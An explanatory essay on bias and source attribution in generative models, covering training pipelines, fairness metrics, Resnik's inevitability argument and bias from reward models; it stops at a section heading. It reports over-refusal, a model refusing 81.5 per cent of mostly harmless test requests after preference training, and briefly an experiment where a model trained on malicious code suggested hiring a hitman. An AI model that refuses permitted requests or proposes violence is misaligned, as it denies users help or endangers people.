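# Bias and source attribution in generative AI, and why firms have no settled solutions

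## How generative models are made and who is involved

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code after training on very large collections of human work. Its core is a generative model, a mathematical function with billions of numbers that a developer adjusts, using examples, until the function can produce similar material. People use these models through products such as chatbots, image services, coding assistants and translation tools in government offices.

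One of two problems with these products is bias, broadly a systematic skew in outputs. Users who asked OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 for a "CEO" got mostly white men (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). No single portrait in such a set is wrong, and the skew is visible only across many of them.

The other is attribution, which in its general sense means linking an output to the sources behind it. Suppose a magazine editor asks an image service for a loose watercolour of a fox crossing a frozen lake, and gets a picture good enough to print. The picture draws on the work of people who painted foxes, ice and watercolours. Neither the editor nor the company that runs the service can name those people, and a painter who thinks she recognises her own brushwork has no record to check.

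### Collecting the data

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model from its data to a product. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre CSCS do so for Apertus, their family of language models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents the first version, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents the second.

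The training data was text from the web. Crawlers, which are programs that copy page after page, had gathered it over many years, and other groups had cleaned the copies and published them as datasets. The Apertus team removed pages whose owners had opted out through robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers that may not copy a site. The team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to older crawls as well. It also deleted personal information and toxic text. The team then trained the first models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data not in English. A token is a word or a piece of one. By the team's conversion, 4,096 tokens make about 3,000 words, so the total is near 11 trillion words.

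The team still had many choices to make after that. For version 1.5 it used a classifier, a small model that grades documents, to keep only the top tenth of documents in each of the hundred languages with the most text. It also set the mix of data, with code and mathematics making up about 15 per cent of the text-only data in the first two stages of the new training and about 41 per cent in the third. Some training text now comes from models instead of people. For the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, the developers used other models to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data.

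### Learning to predict the next word

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. For a language model the task is always the same: given a stretch of text, predict the token that comes next. The simplest possible predictor is a table of counts. Imagine a collection in which the words "the nurse said" occur 1,000 times, with these (invented) continuations:

| Next word | Times | Share |
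|---|---|---|
| she | 540 | 54% |
| he | 180 | 18% |
| the | 120 | 12% |
| they | 80 | 8% |
| any other word | 80 | 8% |

A program could treat the shares as probabilities and write "she" 54 times in 100. It would need no information about nurses beyond the counts.

Tables fail as soon as the text gets longer. Apertus 1.0 has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10²⁵ different sequences of five tokens, but its training text holds only 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens. Most longer passages that a user types therefore do not appear in the training text, and their rows in the table would be blank. A language model replaces the table with a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary from any preceding text. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

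Training sets the values of the parameters, which start out random. The model computes a probability *p* for the token that comes next in a training document, and the training program records a penalty of −log *p*. If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.54 and "he" a probability of 0.18, the penalty, using natural logarithms, is 0.62 when "she" follows and 1.71 when "he" follows. The program then works out which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, and makes it. Over the thousand sentences in the example, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares in the table, so training moves the model's probabilities towards the statistics of its data.

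The Apertus team changed this procedure slightly, leaving 2 per cent of the tokens out of the penalty to make the model less likely to memorise passages. It adjusted the larger model about 1.1 million times, using 8.4 million tokens for each adjustment at first and 16.8 million later.

### Making a picture out of noise

Many image generators, including DALL-E 2, instead learn to estimate the noise in a picture. Developers add random noise to a captioned picture and train a model to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They do this at every noise level, from a light grain to pure static. To make a new picture, the program starts from static. The model estimates the noise in it, given the user's words, and the program subtracts part of that estimate and passes the result back to the model. After dozens of rounds, a clean picture remains. Starting from different static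 produces a different picture. The parameters again hold what the model has learned from millions of captioned images, and the program doesn't look up any of those images in any round.

### Why there is no index back to the sources

A search engine keeps an index that lists, for each word, the documents containing it. It looks up the words of a query in this index and returns a list of pages with their addresses, so the source is part of the result.

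Ordinary training keeps no record of which documents changed which parameters in a generative model. Each training step combines adjustments from millions of tokens, taken from unrelated documents, and applies them to the same shared set of parameters, so no parameter belongs to a single document. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a brief from the organisation behind the widely used open licences, states that models are not designed to store their training data and do not draw on it directly once training is over.

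File sizes give a rough idea of how much of the training data must be lost. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, while the training data the K2 Team released with the family takes up 21.6 terabytes, about 28 times as much. Models can still reproduce some passages closely, which is why the Apertus team altered the penalty, but even a copied passage comes out without a label identifying its source.

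### From predictor to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training trains it to answer questions instead. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the parameters produced by the one before. The later phases therefore adjust the same parameters, using much less data.

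For Apertus 1.5, the team began with some 3.7 million example texts, mostly conversations, along with images and speech. It then trained the model on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests, and reinforced the attempts that succeeded. Next, the team used preference training, which rewards the answers that a judge rates higher. The smaller Apertus model wrote twelve answers to each prompt, and another company's language model scored them for helpfulness, a job many developers pay people to do. Training then made the best answer more probable relative to the worst. Finally, the team trained the smaller model to follow a published charter of principles.

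These later stages can change a model's behaviour a great deal, even though pretraining has finished. Xu and colleagues tested the smaller model on requests that resemble harmful ones but are mostly harmless. It refused 3.6 per cent of them after the stage of example conversations and 81.5 per cent after preference training and the charter stage. Some of those requests should be refused, so the second figure overstates the rate of needless refusal, but the increase is still very large.

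### What the product adds

A finished language model outputs probabilities, and a program picks a token from them, a step called sampling. In the nurse example, drawing in proportion to the probabilities gives "she" in about 54 answers out of 100 and "he" in 18. A setting that always takes the most probable token gives "she" every time. Whoever runs the model usually chooses the setting. Under most settings, the same question can get different answers.

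The model also receives text that the user didn't type. Products commonly put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. The default one for Apertus 1.5 is two sentences long and gives the model's name, its maker and the kinds of input it accepts. The page *apertus v1.5* from LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on one's own computer, has a much longer version that includes a knowledge cutoff of April 2026 and an instruction to verify current information by search. Some products also change the user's request. After the complaints about DALL-E 2, OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to the end of users' prompts without telling them, according to Biderman and colleagues.

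Another addition is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a private collection while the model is answering and pastes the passages it finds into the model's input. Such tools are well suited to archives. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a search and analysis tool that Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, built on Apertus. Its journalists use the tool to go through years of cantonal parliament transcripts. A product can link to the documents it fetches because the retrieval software keeps an index. But as Creative Commons points out, the wording of the answer and any facts the model adds still depend on the parameters.

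Lastly, many products use separate programs, called filters, to check the request before it reaches the model, or the output before it reaches the user, and to block or replace what the operator does not want. A user who sees a refusal seldom learns which part of the system caused it.

### Who knows what, and who controls what

The firm that trains a model is its developer. A firm or public body that uses the model in a product or a decision is a deployer. Rights holders own the rights in works that developers used for training. The people whom the outputs describe are also involved, though they supply nothing and may never use the product.

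| Party | Example from Apertus | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | Datasets, training code, every saved stage of the model | The data, the training, the released weights |
| Deployer | The Canton of Ticino, which translates official documents with Apertus | Its own instructions, documents and users' requests; whatever the developer publishes | Instructions, retrieval, filters and sampling; further training if it holds the weights |
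| Rights holder | The owner of a website in the crawl | Their own works, and outputs they come across | The opt-out file, licence terms |
| Person described | A nurse, or anyone else who appears in an answer | Outputs they come across | Very little, beyond a complaint or a request for deletion |

One company can fill the first two roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When different organizations fill them, neither has full knowledge of the system. Current AI, an international partnership, runs a chatbot called Alpha Chat on Apertus. The university neither operates the chatbot nor manages its user data, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. Current AI did not choose the 15 trillion tokens of training data, but it can inspect them, which is unusual. Most developers of downloadable models release the weights but often reveal little about the data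 beyond the token count, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe. Customers who can use a model only through a company's online service do not get even the weights.

Developers know the most about how their models are made, but even their knowledge is incomplete. The Apertus team, which documents every dataset it uses, had to discard a training run after discovering that its English web, mathematics and code subsets were missing. The files were scattered across personal directories, with no central list. Later, the pretrained model sometimes reproduced instructions for writing picture captions, which the team traced to fragments left in the captions of one dataset. The finished models also sometimes name another company as their maker. The team searched the post-training data and found nothing that conveyed another maker's identity. It suspects machine-written text in the web crawl, or worked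 examples produced by other companies' models, but has not been able to confirm the cause.

Developers have little information about authors from the moment they collect the data. A developer may know only the address of a page that holds an article by one person, comments by others and a photograph from a third source. Whoever runs the site controls the opt-out file, and that person is often not the author. For MINT-1T, a dataset of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues compared two rules. Excluding sites on their exclusion list removed about 2 per cent of the data. Keeping only sites that appeared in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96 per cent. They applied the first rule, so most of the pages they kept came from sites for which they had no record of the operator's wishes.

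The people described in a model's outputs have the least information about how it portrays them. A nurse who reads one answer that calls a nurse "she" learns almost nothing about the other answers, and the deployer owns the logs that would show the pattern. A developer can remove names and addresses from the training text, as the Apertus team did, but this does not change how the remaining text portrays nurses or chief executives.

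## What counts as bias, and whether it can be avoided

A statistical skew is a systematic difference between a model's outputs and some standard of comparison. For example, a model might write "she" after "the nurse said" three times as often as "he". The skew becomes harmful bias when someone also judges it wrong, and the counts alone can't justify that judgement.

The word "discriminate" has a similar double meaning. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can mean telling groups apart or treating one of them unjustly, and that work on fair AI often conflates the two. For example, a chatbot that correctly states that the US draft applies only to men is telling groups apart.

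Harmful bias takes several forms. One is the stereotyped portrayal of a group. In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, the software engineer Dan Luu describes an informal trial, with a few examples, in which he asked ChatGPT for biographies of people in technology. The women's biographies tended to mention diversity work and the men's tended to mention degrees from famous engineering schools, even for people who had no such record. Another form is unequal decisions, which can arise when a firm uses outputs to choose between people, for instance by having a model rank job applications. This harms particular applicants, and the firm can compare outcomes between groups.

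Other users get a product that works less well. Most text on the internet is in English or a few other languages, and *Should ChatGPT be Biased?* gives this as the reason models are more proficient in those languages. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) adds that speakers of languages with little training text may find it harder to improve an answer by rewording the request.

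*Should ChatGPT be Biased?* (2023) lists political and ideological bias as a separate type of bias. Political slant means leaning towards one side of a dispute, and its baseline is especially hard to agree on. In a summary of the arguments over rent control, each side might deserve half the space, a share that matches its support among voters, or whatever the evidence warrants.

### One hundred chief executives

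Suppose a picture editor asks an image service for 100 portraits of "a chief executive", without mentioning gender, and 30 of them show women. Whether the set is biased depends on the baseline, the distribution the portraits ought to match. In the table, the workforce share is the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure for the US in 2023, as cited in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026). The training-data share is invented.

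| Baseline | Women expected in 100 portraits | Verdict on a set with 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | Skewed against women |
| Actual workforce | 31 | About right |
| Training images | 20 | More women than in the data, so the model reduced the skew |

A sample this size has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That margin is too small to explain the differences from 50 and 20, but the difference from 31 falls well within it.

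It is easy to test whether a set of images shows equal numbers of men and women, but accurate sets can fail. Women hold 87 per cent of US registered nursing jobs, so a set with 87 women among 100 nurses would fail. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, applied such a test to four older models and 30 professions, and more than 110 of the 120 model-profession pairs failed. In 50 portraits of a "CEO", Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade drew no women, Meta's Emu drew one, and DALL-E 3 drew 39, or 78 per cent. Because DALL-E 3's figure was 28 percentage points above an equal share and 47 above women's share of US CEOs, Hammad and Sowah asked whether OpenAI had overcorrected.

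Workforce shares depend on which workers one counts, although they seem more factual. The choice matters little for chief executives. Data USA's *Chief executives & legislators*, which also counts lawmakers, gives 29.6 per cent women for 2024. But it matters a great deal for scientists. Gupta and Brown used a baseline of 48 per cent, the share of women across the life, physical and social sciences, though women make up about 20 per cent of physicists and 75 per cent of psychologists. The four versions of Stable Diffusion they tested showed women in 1 to 18 per cent of scientist portraits. The highest share is far below 48 per cent but close to the figure for physicists.

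Comparing images with the workforce can also give different results for different jobs. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, reports that the models amplified occupational stereotypes. This was true in male-dominated jobs, where 93 per cent of the images showed men, compared with 81 per cent of US workers. But in female-dominated jobs, 22.5 per cent of the images showed men, compared with 17 per cent of workers, so the images were slightly less stereotyped than the workforce. A general lean towards men fits both results better than amplified stereotypes do.

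Comparison with the training data answers another question, whether the model enlarged a skew that was already there. This is bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measure it for each occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For the invented chief executives, A is 20 − 30 = −10, a reduction. For engineers, Seshadri and colleagues found 10 per cent women in Stable Diffusion's output and 25 per cent in the training images whose captions contained the word, so A is 40 − 25 = 15.

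That result depends on which captions are counted. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 per cent of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that mentioned gender, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics. The test prompts didn't mention gender. Among the training pictures of engineers whose captions didn't mention it either, 10 per cent showed women, and amplification for engineers falls to zero. Across all the occupations compared, average amplification fell from 12.6 points to 4.4 when the team used only captions that resembled the prompts and left out gender.

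Sometimes the request itself sets the standard for judging bias. An Asian student at MIT asked the image service Playground AI to turn her photograph into a professional LinkedIn portrait, and the result had a white face and blue eyes. Commenters defended it by saying that most professional stock photographs show white people. Luu compares this defence to excusing a garage's booking software that turns a tyre appointment into an oil change because oil changes are more common. The student had supplied a picture of her own face, so how often white people appear in stock photographs was irrelevant.

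A request for just "a chief executive" includes no such standard. Anthis and colleagues say it is an open question whether results for "CEO" should show groups in equal shares or in the proportions found among chief executives where the user lives. An article about who runs companies today may need the actual proportions, while a careers poster for schoolchildren may need equal ones. Wang and colleagues recommend letting the user choose in such cases. Google Translate does this by offering both versions when a Turkish sentence could mean either "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor."

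### When outputs feed a decision

Decisions about people can often be checked against what happens later. For example, a court can check whether a defendant rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. Even with that information, reasonable tests of fairness can contradict each other.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, was biased against black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score rated black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both statements were true, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses one equation to explain how they could be:

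FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation holds within any group, and each symbol is a share of people:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share who reoffend among those the score rates high-risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly rates high-risk.

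Take two groups of 1,000 people and a score with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 400 | 160 |
| All high-risk ratings | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong high-risk ratings | 100 | 40 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in group B. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent while keeping 80 per cent of its high-risk ratings correct would mean missing 80 per cent of its reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 20 per cent while still catching 80 per cent of its reoffenders would also equalise the rates, but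 only half of group B's high-risk ratings would then be correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, the reoffending rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They set three conditions: a score of 30 per cent should mean a 30 per cent chance of reoffending in every group, reoffenders should have the same average score in every group, and so should non-reoffenders. A scoring method, whether human or algorithmic, can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true.

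The theorem does not show which condition to give up. It also takes the base rates as given, and Kleinberg and colleagues define recidivism as a future arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rate is already biased.

### What carries over to open-ended text

The equation applies to a language model whenever a deployer uses it to make yes-or-no judgments about people and can later observe the outcome. A lender that uses a model to flag risky loan applications will face the same conflict. An email draft or a short story has no later outcome to check, so it has no false positive rate.

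Anthis and colleagues argue that general-purpose models cannot meet the stricter technical definitions of fairness. One definition requires a system to make no use of attributes such as gender. A lender can delete the gender column from a table, but this may not be enough. Couples with the Apple Card complained that wives got much lower credit limits than their husbands, although Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, said it did not take gender into account. Ordinary prose has no such column to delete, and language models can often guess a writer's age, location and gender from the text. Removing the clues can damage the meaning. If a story mentions that Alice grew up in Portugal and had an easy time in South America, deleting where she grew up also removes the hint that she could speak the language in Brazil.

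What counts as bias also depends on how a model is used. Gender should not affect a loan decision, but it may be essential to medical advice. Error rates describe a particular population, and a general-purpose model has no fixed population. Even if a developer could make each component of a product fair, the combined product might still be unfair.

Despite the word "impossibility" in their title, Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically and that a new framework might overcome the obstacles. The fairness they call impossible is also very broad, covering all uses at once. They still recommend testing a model for one use and one population, which a deployer can do.

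Many tests avoid these difficulties by requiring a model to treat all groups alike. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 take this approach. They wrote 16,000 questions, and in half of them the right answer distinguishes between groups. One of these describes a clothing store that bans headwear at work. The store may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab.

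In tests in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models were better at treating groups unequally only when a question called for it, but no better at recognising group differences. Instructing models to be unbiased usually made their answers worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same danger, that sanitised outputs may misrepresent what is statistically true.

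Half of the question sets depend on value judgments, such as when affirmative action is appropriate, so someone with different values would mark some answers differently. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users pick the sets that suit their purpose.

### Resnik's case that harmful bias is inevitable

The linguist Philip Resnik takes a more radical position in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025). He argues that harmful bias follows from the basic design of these models and that later correction will not remove it.

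Resnik begins with a neutral definition. Let P(o) be the probabilities that a system gives to its possible outputs when it ignores the input, and P(o|a) the probabilities once it takes input a into account. Then

B = 1 / D(P(o|a) ‖ P(o))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Bias, B, is 1/D, so it is infinite for a system whose probabilities don't change with its input. Suppose a model starts with 75 per cent "she" and 25 per cent "he" for a nurse, and the user then says the nurse is a man. If the model moves to 99 per cent "he", D is 1.32 (using natural logarithms) and B is 0.76. If it moves only to 40 per cent "he", D is 0.054 and B is about 18.

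This definition measures rigidity rather than stereotyping. A model that always wrote "she" for nurses and "he" for surgeons would respond strongly to its input and so get a low B. To define harmful bias, Resnik compares the output with what the system would produce without information that it is wrong to use, such as race. As printed, this second formula also takes the inverse of the divergence, so it is largest when the forbidden information makes no difference. This appears to be backwards, and the formula would match the surrounding text without the inverse. Resnik does not present either definition as final, and the main argument doesn't need them.

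That argument starts from the premise that a language model's purpose is to approximate the probabilities of human text as closely as possible. This is a fair description of pretraining, which trains the model only to minimize the penalty −log *p*. But developers choose which text the model learns to match, as the Apertus team did with its filters, and Resnik concedes that training on selected material might lead to less bias.

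The next premise is that human text reflects people's thoughts, including their prejudices, and that a model this good at predicting text must have captured much of the thinking behind it. This is plausible, but prejudice is only part of what people write. People also complain about stereotypes and argue against them, and the model learns to predict that text too.

Resnik then gives three statements about nurses that are statistically true in the United States today: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the other two merely happen to be true. Using the colour of someone's work clothes as a clue to their job is harmless, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. According to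 Resnik, a model trained only to match text has no basis for telling the three statements apart, because they all appear in its training data as patterns of words that occur together.

This is correct about the training penalty, which is the same whether the missed word was "hospital" or "she". It is less certain that the finished model treats the two patterns alike, because the text it learns from contains traces of the difference. Writers argue about whether people should assume that a nurse is a woman, but hardly anyone argues about whether nurses work in healthcare. Early readers of the paper raised a similar objection, asking how anyone could know that models do not learn the distinction from text. Resnik admits to having no proof, but puts the burden of proof on those who think models do learn it.

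Resnik would not accept good answers from a model as proof that it is unbiased, citing a study in which models described African Americans favourably when asked directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect. This is a good reason to distrust direct questions, but not indirect tests of behaviour, since the study used an indirect test to find the prejudice.

The argument also depends on bias being impossible to repair after pretraining. Resnik doubts that preference training can repair it, because the raters are few, their instructions are vague, and social norms change. Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained state, because otherwise it can lose useful abilities along with harmful ones. Resnik also cites an experiment in which a model trained to write malicious code suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The experiment shows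 that narrow training can have wide, unintended effects, but not that developers can never get the effects they intend.

The weakest step in Resnik's argument is from biased representations to unavoidable harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may need to represent the association between women and shopping to recognise it as a stereotype. Whether harm follows depends on what the model does with the association and what the deployer does with the output. Image models offer a rough comparison. Contreras gave 13 commercial models the same 75 prompts, and the share of men in the images ranged from 46.7 to 73.3 per cent. Contreras takes this as evidence that high bias is a design choice. Contreras works for the company that makes the test, and an overall share near half can hide opposite stereotypes that cancel out. Still, the range suggests that the amount of bias reaching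 users is not fixed. Resnik could reply that some harmful bias will always remain somewhere, and no finite set of tests can rule that out. But this claim is much weaker than the claim that a particular product must do serious harm.

Other readers asked whether the harm was real. Resnik looked for systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory and had difficulty finding any, but replies that signs of danger in laboratory tests are often enough to delay a new drug. Resnik answers the objection that people are biased too by arguing that societies have long experience with human prejudice but little with the kind found in models, and that designs can be changed. Some readers thought the conclusion was obvious, arguing that no one has a neutral point of view and that preference training only replaces one set of biases with another. Resnik has some sympathy with this view.

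The replies also show that Resnik's conclusion is about current models. It assumes general-purpose models, largely unselected text and no evidence from outside language, and Resnik accepts that it could change if these do. Adding pictures to the training data would not be enough by itself to avoid bias, since Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures and still drew very few women as scientists. Resnik would like future systems to separate the fixed meaning of a word from the associations around it, but does not offer a working design.

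## Where bias enters a model's outputs

Resnik traces harmful bias to pretraining on human text. But a product's output also depends on which text the developer kept for training, later training on people's ratings, how the program samples each output, and what the product adds to the user's request. Any of these can create a bias or strengthen or weaken an existing one.

### What the training data contains

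Training data is often at least 90 per cent English where developers release or describe it, according to Biderman and colleagues, whose examples date from 2020 and 2024. Some newer models learn from large amounts of both English and Chinese. The training penalty is an average over all tokens, so even a large improvement on a language that supplies one token in a thousand barely lowers it.

A similar problem occurs with dialects of English. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared Standard American English with African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, using pairs of texts with the same meaning. Models' accuracy on reasoning problems was 3.1 percentage points lower when the problems were in AAVE. Random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

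Some of the difference arises before the model calculates anything, when a program splits the text into tokens. "Building" may be one token and "buildin'" three. In a set of tweets, AAVE needed 0.07 more tokens per word than the standard version. To test whether this caused the lower accuracy, Elle gave nine models the problems split into single characters. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way the user's text is split does not explain it.

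The gap is already visible after pretraining. All nine pretrained models had a higher penalty on AAVE, by an average of 0.56 per token, so they typically gave the actual next token a probability about 43 per cent lower. The reason is probably a shortage of AAVE in the training data, but outsiders cannot check because the developers have not published that data.

Quality filters, such as the classifier that the Apertus team used, can make such shortages worse. Suppose that 2 per cent of the documents in a collection are in a dialect, and the classifier passes 5 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. The dialect's share falls to about 1 per cent, although nobody decided to remove it. These figures are invented. The real effect depends on what the developer used as examples of good writing.

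For image models, captions matter as much as the pictures. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions mention gender at different rates for women and men. At those rates, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of them women, the captions would omit gender for 64 of the women and 560 of the men. A user who asks for "a mechanic" also omits gender, and women appear in only about 10 per cent of the pictures with similar captions, compared with 20 per cent of the whole set.

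### How learning can enlarge a skew

A model that reached the lowest possible penalty would copy the proportions in its data without exaggerating them. Real models fall short of this, often because they rely on whichever feature is easiest to learn. Suppose a classifier must label photographs of equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that 80 per cent of the nurses are women and 80 per cent of the surgeons are men. If the classifier can recognise gender but can hardly tell the uniforms apart, it can still reach 80 per cent accuracy by labelling every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon. Women would then make up 100 per cent of the people it labels as nurses, compared with 80 per cent of the actual nurses.

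Biderman and colleagues cite experiments that fit this account. The classifiers tested amplified bias mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the category they had to learn, and the amplification was linked to the model's capacity and overconfidence. But the experiments took place in controlled settings, and a generator samples from a probability distribution instead of choosing one label, so the results may not apply to generators.

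In image generators, captions explain much of the apparent amplification of bias. Seshadri and colleagues still found some amplification after accounting for captions, but it can't all be attributed to what the model learned, because it includes any bias added while generating the images.

This makes it hard to design a model with a chosen level of bias, which Biderman and colleagues describe as an open problem. Suppose a developer wants an image model to show women in each profession as often as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them there. Training on images with those same proportions is not enough, and no current training method produces the desired result.

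One reason firms have no settled solution is that changing the mix of training pictures corrects only one narrow case at a time. For women to make up 20 per cent of the pictures of a job whose captions leave out gender, they would have to make up about 35 per cent of all the pictures of that job. A different job, caption style or prompt would need a different correction. The calculation also assumes that the model copies the proportions exactly.

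Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller training runs, predict a large model's final prediction error reasonably well. Research on similar forecasts for social bias has only begun, so a developer who wants to change how often an image model depicts women has to train the model, count the women in its pictures, change the data and train again.

### How preference training shifts the odds

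In the usual form of preference training, people compare outputs, and a developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any output a score. Further training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, while a penalty keeps the generative model close to its earlier probabilities. The exact solution to this problem is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a small β, the reward has more effect. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the same formula with β inverted. Real training only approximates it.

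Suppose a pretrained model has two ways to complete a sentence and gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. If the reward for the first is higher by 0.5 and β is 0.5, the first gains a factor of exp(1), or 2.72. Its weight is now 0.70 × 2.72 = 1.90, against 0.30 for the second, and rescaling gives about 86:14. Other settings give other results:

| Reward difference | β | Result, starting from 70:30 |
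|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 70:30 |
| 0.5 in favour of the first | 0.5 | 86:14 |
| 0.5 in favour of the first | 0.1 | 99.7:0.3 |
| 0.5 in favour of the second | 0.5 | 46:54 |

Neutral ratings would leave a skew from pretraining unchanged (first row), but a modest preference among raters can remove almost all variety (third row).

Raters have preferences unrelated to the quality of an output. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated. Half were real photographs, which should have differed little in quality. Among these, people tended to give higher ranks to faces they also rated as more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for their aesthetic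 preference.

The team then checked whether reward models had learned the same preference. It edited 100 faces, changing one of 40 features at a time, and scored the results with five reward models trained on human choices. In four of them, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste. Two scoring models not trained on human preferences didn't show the pattern, which suggests the pattern came from the ratings.

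When Mannering and colleagues trained two image generators to raise such scores, the generated faces became more attractive, younger and more female. In another test, they used ReNO, a method that adjusts the starting noise to increase a picture's score. They asked the image model PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", and average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier trained on labels from a celebrity dataset measured attractiveness, so the numbers reflect the taste of whoever labelled that dataset.

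Race can shift in the same way. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes tests of five reward models on images that differed mainly in race or gender, and each model consistently scored certain groups higher. Using ReNO with two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, turned a diverse set of people into mostly White ones. ImageReward is therefore not neutral in other respects, even though it is relatively insensitive to attractiveness.

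Reward models for text have similar problems. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that they matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could reward harmful stereotypes. Style also affects the score. In tests in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models that judge answers favoured the more structured answer 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 per cent of the time. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that there is little information on who rated the answers in most of these datasets, so it is often impossible to check whether the raters were representative.

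Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of that model's values alongside what it learns from raters. They studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model rated "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one rated variations of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The difference was already present in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma. Pretraining can therefore influence the final product twice, through the generative model and through the reward model that scores its outputs.

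A reward model's bias can also depend on the task. In the dialect study, Elle gave ten reward models the same problem and answer in both dialects. On average, they scored the standard version higher for algorithm problems and the AAVE version higher for logic and planning. The differences were small, and because their direction changed with the task, these rewards would be unlikely to correct the gap left by pretraining.

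Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that preference training teaches a model to give unbiased answers to direct questions but leaves intact the associations that affect its decisions. Their evidence includes the study of dialect prejudice that Resnik also cites. The paper is a commentary with no new experiment, and it doesn't show that every form of preference training must have this result.

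### How the choice of output changes the skew

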